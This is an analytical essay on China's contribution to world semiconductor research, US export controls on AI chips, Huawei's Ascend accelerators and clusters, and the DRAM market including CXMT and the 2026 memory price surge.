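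A Chinese technology columnist quoted in Asia Times suggested that stacked 14 nm chips could match the performance of 3 nm or 5 nm ones. That may be possible for some tasks if heat and cost don't matter. But stacking two old chips roughly doubles the silicon a buyer pays for, and each transistor still uses as much energy as before. Shorter wires save some energy, though probably not enough to make up for being several process generations behind.

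The argument that most Chinese research is catch-up is based largely on manufacturing. China's programmes concentrate on replacing tools, materials and software that foreign companies already sell. Even Huawei's chip stacking resembles TSMC's plan to stack A14 chips in 2029.

A new design from CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, shows why it can be hard to separate the two kinds of research. The company's 2027 conference paper describes memory that uses upright transistors to save space and puts the memory cells and their control circuits on separate wafers. SK Hynix presented a similar structure in 2025 and Samsung did so in early 2026, so CXMT is a year or two behind in showing a chip and did not invent the general approach. But no company has mass-produced this kind of memory. Samsung reported that its version leaks charge, and Ahmad and colleagues expect production only in the later part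 of the decade. If CXMT solves the leakage first, it will have advanced the state of the art despite starting behind.

The evidence favours the optimistic view for circuit design and basic materials research, and the sceptical view for manufacturing. A new circuit can reach a product within a few years, but only a company with a good enough factory can use it. New materials might make China's weakness in lithography less important, though probably not before the late 2030s. Until then, a good Chinese idea may help TSMC, which can manufacture it at the leading edge, more than a Chinese chipmaker.

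### Who works with whom

Chinese chip researchers collaborate less with foreign colleagues than American chip researchers do. In 2024, 17 percent of Chinese semiconductor papers had a foreign co-author, compared with 53 percent of American ones.

The size of the two countries explains part of this gap, because a researcher in China has a huge number of possible partners at home. If every paper had two authors picked at random from around the world, about 97 percent of the papers with an American author and 72 percent of those with a Chinese author would be international. The actual American rate is a little over half of its random rate, and the Chinese rate is less than a quarter of its own. Researchers in China therefore work with foreign partners less often than expected from the country's size, but the shortfall is smaller than the raw percentages suggest.

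The United States and China are still each other's most frequent foreign partner in the field. Their researchers wrote 25,530 papers together from 2002 to 2023, and by the end of 2024 the total was nearly 27,000. That implies roughly 1,400 joint papers in 2024, compared with an average of about 1,160 a year before then. The estimate is rough because the two totals come from different versions of the database, and the long-run average could hide a fall since the late 2010s. Collaboration has become a small part of Chinese output, about 3 percent of the papers published in 2024, but it is probably more than a tenth of the American total. A complete break would therefore affect American universities more than Chinese ones, at least in the number of papers.

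Political pressure has made joint research between the US and China riskier. From 2018 to 2022 the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that also led to prosecutions of academics over undisclosed ties to China. The economist Philippe Aghion and several colleagues later found that the average quality of papers fell among Chinese researchers who had previously worked with Americans, and that the best researchers were affected most. Their study covered many fields, so the effect in chip research could be larger or smaller.

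Some knowledge still spreads when researchers collaborate less. Anyone can read a published paper, and Huawei is due to describe its stacked chips in San Francisco to an audience that will include its competitors. But readers can't easily learn from a paper which steps tend to go wrong. People usually learn that by working together or changing jobs. As the divide grows, circuit designs and new materials will probably keep spreading, while the two sides increasingly duplicate each other's work on manufacturing.

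### How much China adds to the world's research effort

Suppose that China's rise over 15 years has left the world with 1.5 times as much chip research as it would otherwise have. In plain notation, the growth this adds each year is

added growth = ln(M) / T

where M is the multiple, T is the number of years and ln is the natural logarithm. With M at 1.5 and T at 15, the result is 2.7 percent a year. On Bloom and colleagues' figures, that covers 39 percent of the 7 percent a year by which effort had to grow to sustain Moore's law. If half of the Chinese work only repeats what others already know, M falls to 1.25, and China covers 21 percent.

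The figures for papers and spending can replace the assumed 1.5. In the National Science Foundation's series, Chinese papers added 8 percent to the rest of the world's total in 2002 and 72 percent in 2023. China's growth therefore multiplied world output by about 1.59 over 21 years, adding 2.2 percent a year.

M is lower when measured by research spending. Intel's $16 billion was 16 percent of the industry's research spending in 2023, according to TechInsights' *America's Chip Suppliers Continue to Dominate R&D Spending* (2024), so the world total was about $100 billion. The 20 largest companies raised their spending by 17 percent in 2024, TechSpot reports. If the whole industry's spending also grew by 17 percent in 2024, and somewhat more slowly in 2025, it reached about $130 billion in 2025. Without the $15 billion from China's listed companies, it would have been $115 billion, which makes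 M 1.13.

That probably understates the Chinese effort, because Chinese engineers usually earn less. If they earn half as much, $15 billion pays for as many of them as $30 billion would elsewhere. Counting unlisted companies, universities and state laboratories might double the figure again. Both adjustments are guesses, but reaching 1.5 requires assumptions like these.

| Basis for the estimate | M | Added growth per year | Share of the 7% covered | Share if half is duplication |
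|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round-number example, 15 years | 1.5 | 2.7% | 39% | 21% |
| Semiconductor papers, 2002–2023 | 1.59 | 2.2% | 31% | 18% |
| Listed companies' spending, 15 years | 1.13 | 0.8% | 12% | 6% |
| The same, with wages at half the level elsewhere | 1.26 | 1.5% | 22% | 12% |
| The same, with as much again from unlisted bodies | 1.52 | 2.8% | 40% | 22% |

The spending rows are calculated as if China did almost no chip research 15 years ago, which somewhat overstates its contribution. None of the rows account for any effect of China's rise on how much research others do. ITIF argues that subsidised Chinese competitors have reduced American research budgets, and the number of American papers has been falling since 2018. Any research that other countries dropped because of China should be subtracted from the total. Competition could also lead other countries to do more research,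 as when fear of Japan led to SEMATECH.

In an alternative calculation, Bloom and colleagues allow for researchers getting in each other's way and find that research productivity falls more slowly. China's contribution shrinks in the same proportion, so it still offsets about the same share of the decline.

Duplication matters much more, and nobody has measured it. Half is a convenient assumption for the share of research that is duplicated, but the true share is probably much higher for lithography and other manufacturing tools and lower for circuits at the design conference. Companies spend far more on research than universities do, and Chinese companies are mostly catching up, so the 12 to 22 percent in the last two rows of the table seems more plausible than the 39 percent in the round-number example, which leaves out duplication.

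Part of the gain is also temporary. A large country can go from doing almost no chip research to doing a great deal only once. After that, its annual contribution to growth in world research effort equals its share of that effort times its own growth rate. China's plan for the electronics industry implies that research budgets will grow by about 8 percent a year if companies keep spending the same share of revenue. At 12 percent of the world's effort, that adds about one percentage point a year, and at 40 percent it would add about three. Rising wages would reduce both figures. Even so, as Chinese companies get closer to the frontier, more of their research should be new, so China's annual contribution could grow even after the easiest expansion is over.

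## AI chips under export controls

China's chip research can advance the frontier only if Chinese companies can turn it into products. Since October 2022, the United States has used export controls to try to prevent that for AI chips. The controls have pushed Chinese buyers towards Chinese chips and probably raised Chinese research spending, and there is little sign yet that they have reduced American research. But most of the money behind the best AI chips comes from American companies that expect to sell AI services, and only a small part is spent because of national rivalry.

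### The rules since 2022

The American government wanted to hold back Chinese AI and supercomputing by cutting off access to the best chips, as CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* explains. It also wanted to slow China's efforts to build a self-sufficient chip industry, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*.

| Date | Chips | Tools and memory |
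|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | US requires licences to sell the most advanced AI chips to China | US does the same for tools that make advanced chips |
| 2023 | US adds weaker chips that Nvidia had designed for China | Japan and the Netherlands restrict more of their own tools |
| December 2024 | – | US adds high-bandwidth memory and more tools |
| January–July 2025 | US issues a worldwide licensing system, then drops it; restricts Nvidia's H20, then relents | – |
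| December 2025 | US approves sales of Nvidia's faster H200 to China | – |
| November 2026 | US restricts renting chips to Chinese companies abroad | US tightens checks on factories that make chips for outside designers |

The newest rule addresses Chinese companies' ability to rent Nvidia's best chips in foreign data centres when they can't buy them. Since 19 November 2026, a seller has needed a licence if it knows that a data centre will give Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, Nvidia's leading chip of 2022. The rule also requires licences for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies.

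Soon after Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, the Chinese government reportedly urged some companies to delay buying it and use Chinese chips instead, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026). Chinese policy has therefore also contributed to Nvidia's lost sales in China.

### Huawei's chips

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI accelerators. Epoch AI reports that Huawei's main chip of 2026, the Ascend 950, does about half as much 8-bit arithmetic per second as the H100.

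Chinese AI chips trail Nvidia's mainly because of manufacturing. SMIC makes the Chinese chips without EUV machines and fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. TSMC fits about 224 million with the process it uses for Nvidia's Rubin. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this twofold lead until at least 2030.

SMIC's process also seems to leave more defects, which limits how big a chip Huawei can make. In a simple model,

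share of chips without a defect = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the chip's area. Huawei's previous accelerator, the 910C, combined two pieces of silicon of about 6.65 square centimetres each, many of which TSMC had made. The 950 combines two of about 4 square centimetres. If D were 0.3, about 14 percent of the larger pieces would be free of defects, compared with 30 percent of the smaller ones. (The value of D is only an illustration.) Huawei therefore gave up some speed to get more working chips.

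Huawei also has too little high-bandwidth memory, so it makes two versions of its 950 chip. Reading a user's request takes an AI model a lot of arithmetic, but the speed of writing the answer depends mostly on how quickly the chip gets data from memory. The version for reading requests appears to use cheaper, slower memory, and Huawei saves the scarce memory for the version that writes answers.

In September 2026 Huawei moved up the release of its next chip, the 960DT, by three quarters, to the first quarter of 2027. Ma reports that the company plans a new chip every year until 2029. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) describes a cluster of 15,488 chips that runs at 120 exaflops, or 7.7 petaflops per chip. That is almost four times the 950's speed with 4-bit numbers, if the cluster figure is also for 4-bit numbers.

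Epoch AI still expects Huawei's chips to be three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. It forecasts that Nvidia's best chip will be 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's in 2027, though the gap could be smaller if the 960 arrives early and is as fast as the cluster figure implies. The 950 and 960 use the same manufacturing process, and the next process is only about 20 percent denser, so Huawei must get most of its improvement by putting more silicon into each package.

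LogicFolding, Huawei's method of stacking layers of circuits, is meant to overcome this limit, but the first Ascend chip to use it is not due until 2030. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack circuits in its Feynman generation in 2028, using a much denser process.

### Linking many weaker chips

Huawei makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 of its 910C chips so closely that they can work almost as one machine, while Nvidia's standard rack links 72 chips. A 910C has about 0.76 times the computing power of an Nvidia H100, and an Nvidia B300 has about 2.5 times. CloudMatrix therefore has about 1.6 times the computing power of a B300 rack, but uses more than five times as many chips.

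Huawei's next system will connect 8,192 chips in eight groups of 16 racks, with 64 chips per rack. In Nvidia's rack, all the chips can exchange data at full speed at once. In Huawei's larger system, data for a distant chip has to travel over shared links, which can become congested. Programmers can partly avoid this by keeping related work on neighbouring chips. Epoch AI notes that Huawei hasn't published measurements showing how well the system performs under congestion.

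Connecting several racks with optical links is the most original part of Huawei's work on AI chips, and export controls gave the company a strong reason to try it. Huawei's CloudMatrix already does this, while Nvidia plans to do it in 2028. Huawei did not invent the general approach, since Google has linked thousands of its own accelerators with optical switches for years. Large systems also cost more to run. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* estimated that CloudMatrix is about half as cost-efficient as the systems American companies can buy. The same commenter thought China could overtake the United States in computing power after 2030 if it masters extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography and America runs short of electricity.

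DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI companies, has had more success running models on Huawei's Ascend chips than training them. It tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Training is especially demanding because thousands of chips have to stay synchronized for weeks. Running a finished model is easier, and by December 2026, Ascend 950 chips were handling a substantial share of the live traffic for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

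Other Chinese companies say they have trained large models without Nvidia. Meituan, best known for food delivery, claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China examines this claim in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. The software for Chinese chips still has more bugs and poorer documentation than Nvidia's, so developers will probably keep preferring Western chips when they can get them, according to Epoch AI's *Why China Isn't About to Leap Ahead of the West on Compute*. But if the controls force more developers to use Huawei's Ascend chips, those developers will find and report more bugs, and Huawei's software should improve faster.

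### How far behind China is

Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 put Huawei much further behind in total computing power than in the number of chips.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips produced in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Their computing power, in H100s | 880,000 | 23 million |
| 4-bit speed of the Ascend 950DT and the B300 | 2 petaflops | 13.5 petaflops |
| Approximate price of each | $20,000 (assumed) | $40,000 |
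| 4-bit speed per dollar | 0.10 teraflops | 0.34 teraflops |
| Memory bandwidth per dollar | 0.2 gigabytes a second | 0.2 gigabytes a second |

Huawei's output is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, and at most 6 percent within Epoch AI's range of uncertainty. Huawei compares better in the last row. Its 950DT may offer about the same value as Nvidia's chip for work that depends mainly on how fast a chip can fetch data, although Nvidia would still have an advantage because its software is better.

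About a third of Huawei's 2026 chips use foreign high-bandwidth memory that it stockpiled or smuggled in. If Huawei could use only Chinese memory, Nvidia's output would be about 200 times Huawei's in 2026 and 100 times in 2028, based on Epoch AI's estimates. If the gap kept halving every two years, Huawei would catch up around 2041. This is a rough extrapolation, and Chinese EUV machines or a slump at Nvidia could let Huawei catch up sooner.

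Nvidia's share of China's data-centre AI chips fell to 34 percent in the first half of 2026, and its shipments there fell by 44 percent to 678,000, according to IDC figures reported in *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026). Huawei had 28 percent, and four smaller Chinese suppliers together had 19 percent. Their combined 47 percent is close to TrendForce's full-year projection of 50 percent, cited in CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. Huawei has postponed selling its AI chips abroad because it can't make enough for customers in China.

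Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated the computing power of Huawei's site at Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of the largest data centres in China. They counted the cooling units visible in satellite images to estimate how much electricity the buildings could use, then used Huawei's sales figures to work out which chips were probably inside. They estimated that the site has the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

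Horinger's capacity was about 7 percent of that of the largest AI data centre in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Colossus 2 has since grown to 1.475 million H100-equivalents as of 27 November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, which reduces Horinger's share to about 5.5 percent. Two other Chinese sites may be slightly larger than Horinger, but not by enough to change the comparison.

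Horinger also uses a lot of electricity for the computing it does. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates its power capacity at 170 megawatts, or about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent. An Nvidia server with eight H100s needs at most about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, and newer models are more efficient. China has plenty of electricity, so this is less of a problem there than it would be in the United States.

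In January 2026 Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that American laboratories had ten to a hundred times as much computing power as Chinese ones. He added that Chinese companies used most of theirs to serve customers, which left little for research.

### Do the controls make China innovate more?

The clearest evidence that export controls can increase research comes from a 2007 US rule that restricted exports to China of some civilian goods that also had military uses. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared companies affected by the rule with companies that used similar goods that it didn't cover. The affected companies raised research spending by 49.1 percent and patenting by 41.3 percent. Patents in technologies related to the restricted goods rose by 65.1 percent, but other patents also rose by 41.6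 percent, so the companies did more than try to copy what they could no longer buy.

American tariffs had the opposite effect. Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of the US–China Trade War on Chinese Innovation*, found that Chinese companies more exposed to the tariffs filed fewer patents, and that their patents became less similar to recent American ones. The opposite effects of tariffs and export controls make sense if companies do research when they expect customers, because tariffs take foreign customers away from Chinese companies and export controls remove their foreign competitors at home.

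In fields that Washington restricted, American companies' patent applications in China fell by 12 to 40 percent compared with other fields, according to *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025). Chinese companies did not file significantly fewer applications at home, but they did file fewer abroad, perhaps because they expected to sell less in the United States.

*The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation* (2026) tests a different assumption behind the controls, that Chinese inventors depend on American science. It matches phrases in 6.7 million Chinese patents to the scientific papers they probably came from. Earlier studies relied on patents that Chinese inventors had also filed abroad, which are only about 1 percent of the total. The study finds that China relies increasingly on its own science. But patents reveal little about chip manufacturing, where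 China still depends most on other countries.

Economists disagree about how the US Entity List affects research by Chinese companies. American suppliers need a licence to sell to companies on the list. Some studies find that listed companies then produced fewer and worse patents, mainly because they worked less with American inventors. Others find that listed companies and their Chinese suppliers did more research. Companies that already had many patents seem to suffer less, which may explain part of the disagreement. Huawei could afford to replace its lost suppliers, but a small company with one American partner might not be able to.

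The fall in Nvidia's Chinese sales gives a rough idea of how much extra research the AI chip controls could lead to in China. Nvidia shipped about 530,000 fewer chips to China in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. If Chinese companies had replaced them all at $20,000 each, they would have gained almost $11 billion in sales. China's listed chip companies spend about 10.45 percent of revenue on research, which would mean about $1.1 billion of extra research spending in six months. If that continued for a year, it would equal about 15 percent of what the listed companies spent on research in 2025.

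That is a substantial increase, but Huawei already has more orders than it can fill because it is short of memory and manufacturing capacity. The controls on tools and memory therefore limit how much it can sell to the customers it gained from the controls on chips. Much of the additional research goes into replacing those tools and memory, which is mostly catch-up work. The controls have probably made China do more research, but they have also made much of that research less useful to the rest of the world.

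### Do they reduce American research?

Critics of the controls worry that American chipmakers will have less to spend on research if they lose their Chinese customers. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* tests this most directly, using the 30 companies in a leading index of semiconductor shares. It used statements from earnings calls to identify the companies the controls had affected, then compared their spending in the two years before and after.

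| | Affected companies | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Research spending after the 2019 limits on Huawei | about +30% | about +30% |
| Patent filings after the 2019 limits | +21% | +12% |
| Research spending after the October 2022 controls | +68% | +27% |

The controls targeted AI chips, so the affected companies were also the ones that gained most from the AI boom, as CSIS acknowledges. The 2022 result therefore does not mean that losing customers made companies do more research. Their research spending rose by 68 percent. If the controls had cut it by a tenth, it would have risen by 87 percent without them, and this comparison could not have detected the difference. The averages also give small and large companies equal weight. The study shows that any harm was small compared with the growth in spending on AI.

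*Securing Technological Leadership?*, a New York Fed study by Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), found clearer costs. It covered 156 American suppliers and 250 occasions between 2010 and 2022 when the US government restricted one of their Chinese customers. The suppliers' shares fell 2.5 percent more than market movements would predict, a combined loss of about $130 billion. Their revenue, profits and employment fell relative to those of similar companies. The suppliers also dropped Chinese customers that the rules did not cover and did not make up for the losses elsewhere within three years.

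But their capital spending did not fall significantly, and on average only 9.4 percent of these suppliers' customers were Chinese. Most of the study period also came before the AI boom. The study therefore supports the claim that controls cost American companies money, but it provides less evidence about whether they slowed progress at the frontier.

Toolmakers' sales to China rose at first. Revenue from China grew faster than revenue from the rest of the world every year from 2016 to 2024 at Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, three large American toolmakers. Export Compliance Daily's *Researcher Export Controls Should Make China Tech Goals as Expensive and Complicated* (2024) reports this finding from CSIS, which thought Chinese factories were buying early because they expected tighter rules. Early purchases bring in money for research now but reduce later sales, so the full cost may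 not have appeared yet.

Nvidia has already lost a large amount of Chinese revenue at once. In the quarter to July 2025 it sold no H20s in China, and its sales of the chip fell by $4 billion, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Its revenue from data-centre computing fell only 1 percent from the previous quarter, to $33.8 billion, because demand elsewhere replaced most of the lost sales. Nvidia's research spending rose from $12.9 billion to $18.5 billion that financial year. In a slump, demand elsewhere might not make up for such a loss.

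### When controls backfire

Crosignani and colleagues describe a model by Clayton and colleagues in which a dominant country can gain from export controls even though its own companies lose value. They also cite a model by Liu and colleagues (2024) in which technology passes between countries and a broad restriction on chips could make the country that imposes it better off. Both models are about whether the country gains, not whether computers improve faster, and a policy could benefit the country while preventing computers from improving faster.

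The evidence above suggests that controls are most likely to backfire when a government bans finished chips but still allows sales of the tools for making them, because local chipmakers then have a protected market and the means to supply it. That is roughly what happened while Chinese factories were stockpiling equipment. If a government instead bans tools and memory but allows chips, local producers have less reason to improve. The 2025 approval of H200 sales moved American policy some way in this direction.

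Selling China more chips also has a drawback for Washington, because a policy that best protects American chipmakers' revenue can be the one that most helps Chinese AI companies. Three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*.

### Who pays for the best AI chips

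Nvidia used to release a new generation of data-centre chips about every two years. It now has a major release almost every year, with Blackwell Ultra in 2025, Rubin in 2026 and Feynman due in 2028. Nvidia claims that Rubin does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as Blackwell. Huawei has also adopted a yearly schedule, but its chips are years behind Nvidia's, so they are unlikely to be the reason Nvidia sped up.

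American cloud companies are a more likely cause. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend up to about $740 billion on plant and equipment in 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026), compared with about $410 billion in 2025. Nvidia's revenue doubled from a year earlier to $115.8 billion in its latest quarter, and about 93 percent of it came from data centres, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

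| Spending or sales | Approximate amount |
|---|---|
| Planned capital spending by four American cloud companies, 2026 | $740 billion |
| Nvidia's revenue, one quarter | $116 billion |
| Nvidia's research, one financial year | $18.5 billion |
| AI chips supplied by Chinese companies, first half of 2026 | $12 billion |
| Public money for chip research in six national programmes, per year | $6 billion |

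These amounts measure different things, and the cloud companies' total includes buildings and power supplies, but the differences are large enough to be informative. Nvidia alone spends about three times as much on research as the six programmes provide in an average year. The Chinese figure comes from a market estimate, reported by Zhang, that China supplied 6 percent of the world's AI chips by value. Even if national rivalry accounted for all of those sales, it would explain only a small part of the market.

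The same customers compete with Nvidia. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta design their own accelerators, and AMD sells chips that can replace Nvidia's in many systems. This gives Nvidia a reason to improve quickly, because a customer with its own chip can buy fewer of Nvidia's. Competition has done less to bring down prices. Nvidia made a profit of $65.3 billion in the same quarter, or 56 cents for every dollar of revenue.

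Rivalry, mainly between companies, seems to be helping AI chips improve. AI laboratories compete to train better models, cloud companies compete to host them, and chip designers compete to supply both. The computing capacity of the world's AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. That growth continued through every tightening and loosening of the controls.

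### Separating commercial demand from rivalry with China

The figures above count only direct spending, but national rivalry can also affect private companies. Del Sozzo (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, attributes demand for AI computing to "intense competition between both companies and countries". Governments may approve power plants faster or tolerate larger companies because they fear China. But executives may mention China to win political support for projects they would have built anyway, so their speeches are poor evidence of their motives.

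A better way to tell why companies are buying chips is to see what changes their spending. If they are buying chips to earn money, their orders should follow revenue from AI services and the cost of borrowing. If they are buying chips to stay ahead of China, orders should rise when a Chinese competitor does well and fall when relations improve.

DeepSeek provided a partial test of whether competition from China makes American companies buy more chips. In January 2025 it released a strong model that it said had cost little to train, and Nvidia lost about $590 billion of its market value in a day. Investors evidently worried that AI companies would need fewer chips, and did not expect a race with China to make them buy more. The cloud companies then increased their spending. They may have done so because cheaper AI could attract more customers, because a stronger rival alarmed them, or both.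 When Washington approved H200 sales to China later that year, American companies did not cut their spending.

Chinese companies' purchases are a clearer test of how national rivalry affects spending, at least when both Nvidia and Chinese chips are on sale. A company that buys Ascend chips because it can't get Nvidia's may simply want computing power. But if it could have bought H200s and chose a more expensive or less reliable Chinese system because Beijing asked it to, the extra cost is a measure of national rivalry. To calculate that cost, researchers would need the prices companies paid and the speeds they achieved, which few companies publish.

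We would learn more from a fall in AI spending. American telecommunications companies raised their capital spending from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, then cut it to $49 billion in 2002 (Marciniak 2026, *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*). The same proportional fall would cut the four cloud companies' spending from $740 billion to about $300 billion a year.

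If national rivalry were a major cause of the boom, we would expect governments to replace much of the lost demand. They would need to spend about $440 billion a year. The CHIPS and Science Act provided only $52.7 billion for the chip industry, plus a tax credit for factories, and China's three national chip funds total about $100 billion over a decade. More likely, American orders would collapse while China kept investing for security reasons. Huawei might then get closer to Nvidia because the most advanced chips were improving more slowly.

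Research spending would probably fall less than sales, at least at first. Nvidia's profit from its latest quarter alone could pay for about three and a half years of research at last year's rate. If Nvidia went back to releasing new generations of chips every two years anyway, that would be good evidence that its customers' spending had determined how often it released them. A slump might still make computing cheaper for a while, because data centres would have spare capacity to rent out. But accelerators become outdated much faster than the fibre-optic cables left over from the telecommunications boom, so the surplus would not last as long.

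## Memory chips and subsidised Chinese competition

Memory makers have been through many slumps like the one that could hit AI chips. Memory is one of the few advanced products in which state-backed Chinese companies have come close to the leaders. CXMT, China's largest maker of DRAM (a computer's working memory), earned 9 percent of global DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Despite this competition, memory has become several times more expensive in a year, because AI companies want more of it than the world's factories can make.

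### How three companies came to dominate

A memory factory takes two or three years to build, and one company's DRAM works about as well as another's. When memory is scarce, prices rise steeply because nobody can build a computer without it. Every maker then orders new factories, which open at about the same time and produce more memory than buyers need. Prices collapse, but the makers keep producing because they have already spent most of the money on buildings and machines, and even a low price brings in some cash.

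Each slump removed some of the weaker companies. Germany's Qimonda went bankrupt in 2009 and Japan's Elpida in 2012, and Micron bought Elpida the following year. By early 2020, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron had 94 percent of the DRAM market, according to ITIF's *Moore's Law Under Attack* (2021).

The survivors could afford to keep developing new chips while they were losing money. A memory maker needs to do this to have new products to sell in the next boom. Micron's revenue fell by half between its 2022 and 2023 financial years, from $30.8 billion to $15.5 billion, but it kept research spending at $3.1 billion and cut spending on factories instead.

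### CXMT's first ten years

CXMT began in Hefei in 2016. Under a 2017 agreement, a city investment company was to raise four fifths of the 18 billion yuan needed for the first factory, and one of the national chip funds later bought a stake. CXMT got patents and technical documents that had belonged to Qimonda, so it didn't have to start from nothing. By 2021 it was making 19 nm memory, two or three generations behind the leaders.

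In October 2022 the United States restricted tools for making DRAM with a half-pitch (half the distance between repeated features) of 18 nm or less. In September 2026 CXMT announced mass production on its fifth-generation platform, G5, which has a half-pitch of 11.95 nm in the memory array (Zhang and Tao, 2026, *Chinese chipmaker CXMT's 5th-generation memory-chip platform enters mass production*). The platform's first products are phone memory chips that hold 24 gigabits, 50 percent more than the previous generation.

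CXMT can't buy EUV machines, which its Korean competitors use for some layers. It makes the finest features by quadruple patterning, in which a factory prints one line, uses coatings on its sides to make two, and repeats the process to make four. CXMT describes the result as comparable with the best processes in mass production, but *CXMT closes in on DRAM leaders with G5 process breakthrough* (Li, 2026) makes clear that this is the company's own claim. Small features also don't guarantee cheap chips, because quadruple patterning adds so many steps.

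In *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?*, Chen (2026) lists CXMT's main weaknesses as the share of its chips that work, its access to equipment, and high-bandwidth memory. An analyst Chen quotes calls the remaining gap "hard to close". Ezell, the ITIF researcher who wrote *Moore's Law Under Attack*, also found in *How Innovative Is China in Semiconductors?* (2024) that Chinese companies trailed in memory.

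Much of CXMT's new work still follows others. The industry published its latest standard for low-power memory, LPDDR6, in July 2025, with speeds of up to 14.4 gigabits a second. CXMT's version should reach 12.8, and on an optimistic timetable volume production could start in the first half of 2027, according to China Daily's *CXMT to join front-runners with new chip* (2026). But CXMT plans to send customers samples of server memory with its new upright transistors by the end of 2026, and these transistors could make each memory cell a third smaller.

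YMTC is better evidence that a subsidised company can advance the technology. It also started in 2016 with state backing, and it makes flash memory, which keeps data when the power is off. In 2018 it introduced a way to build memory cells and their control circuits on separate wafers and bond them together. Samsung, the world's largest memory maker, has since licensed YMTC's bonding patents, according to local media reports that Chen cites. If the reports are right, Chinese subsidies helped pay for research that Samsung wanted to use.

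CXMT's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 118.7 billion yuan (about $17.8 billion), seven times that of a year earlier. Zhang reports that its chief executive credited new capacity, a faster ramp-up of production and shortage prices. Most of the growth came from higher prices. World DRAM revenue rose 4.7-fold over the same period, so CXMT's sales would have risen as much even if its market share had stayed the same. Its gross margin reached 89.5 percent, according to *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장* (박, 2026). CXMT needed state money to survive its early years, but it can now pay for its own expansion, at least until prices fall.

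### The shortage that began in 2025

Micron estimates that a recent version of the high-bandwidth memory in AI accelerators takes about three times as much wafer area per bit as ordinary DRAM. If makers move 10 percent of their wafers from ordinary DRAM to high-bandwidth memory, those wafers produce only about a third as many bits, so total output falls by almost 7 percent even though the number of wafers stays the same.

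By 2026, however, ordinary memory was driving the shortage. AI agents use many conventional processors as well as accelerators, and each processor needs DRAM. In Nvidia's latest racks, memory per processor has nearly tripled to 1.5 terabytes, according to 凤凰网's *全球DRAM营收同比暴增369%* (2026). Revenue from high-bandwidth memory almost doubled in the year to the third quarter, but revenue from the standard DRAM in PCs and servers rose sixfold.

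World DRAM revenue reached nearly $200 billion that quarter, while bits shipped rose by only about 4 percent. If shipments also grew by about 4 percent over the full year, the average price rose about 4.5-fold, to $1.90 a gigabit. Even if shipments had grown by 25 percent, the price would have almost quadrupled.

| Quarter | Change in DRAM prices from the previous quarter |
|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2026 | about +80% |
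| Third quarter of 2026 | about +40% |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 (forecasts) | +10 to 20% |
| First quarter of 2027 (forecast) | +5 to 10% |
| Second quarter of 2027 (forecast) | +3 to 8% |
| Third and fourth quarters of 2027 (forecast) | 0 to +5% each |

The first two rows come from 东方财富网's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026), and the forecasts for 2027 come from EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). Together they imply that prices roughly tripled between the first and last quarters of 2026. Long-term contracts cap the price of about half the memory sold, so not every buyer pays the full increase (박, *3분기 D램 매출 24.5% 증가…삼성 1위 수성·SK 43% 성장*, 2026).

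Memory price increases this large can make computing more expensive even while chips improve. Suppose memory makes up a fifth of a server's cost and its price quadruples. The server then costs 60 percent more. Even if its processors are 49 percent faster for the same money, the recent annual gain for AI chips, a dollar buys about 7 percent less computing than a year before.

TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimates that memory will take 47 percent of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027. It expects their total capital spending to rise by 50 percent in 2027. On those figures, spending on everything except memory would fall by about 9 percent, so the whole increase would go to memory makers. TrendForce has since lowered its forecast of memory sales in 2027, which makes that outcome less likely.

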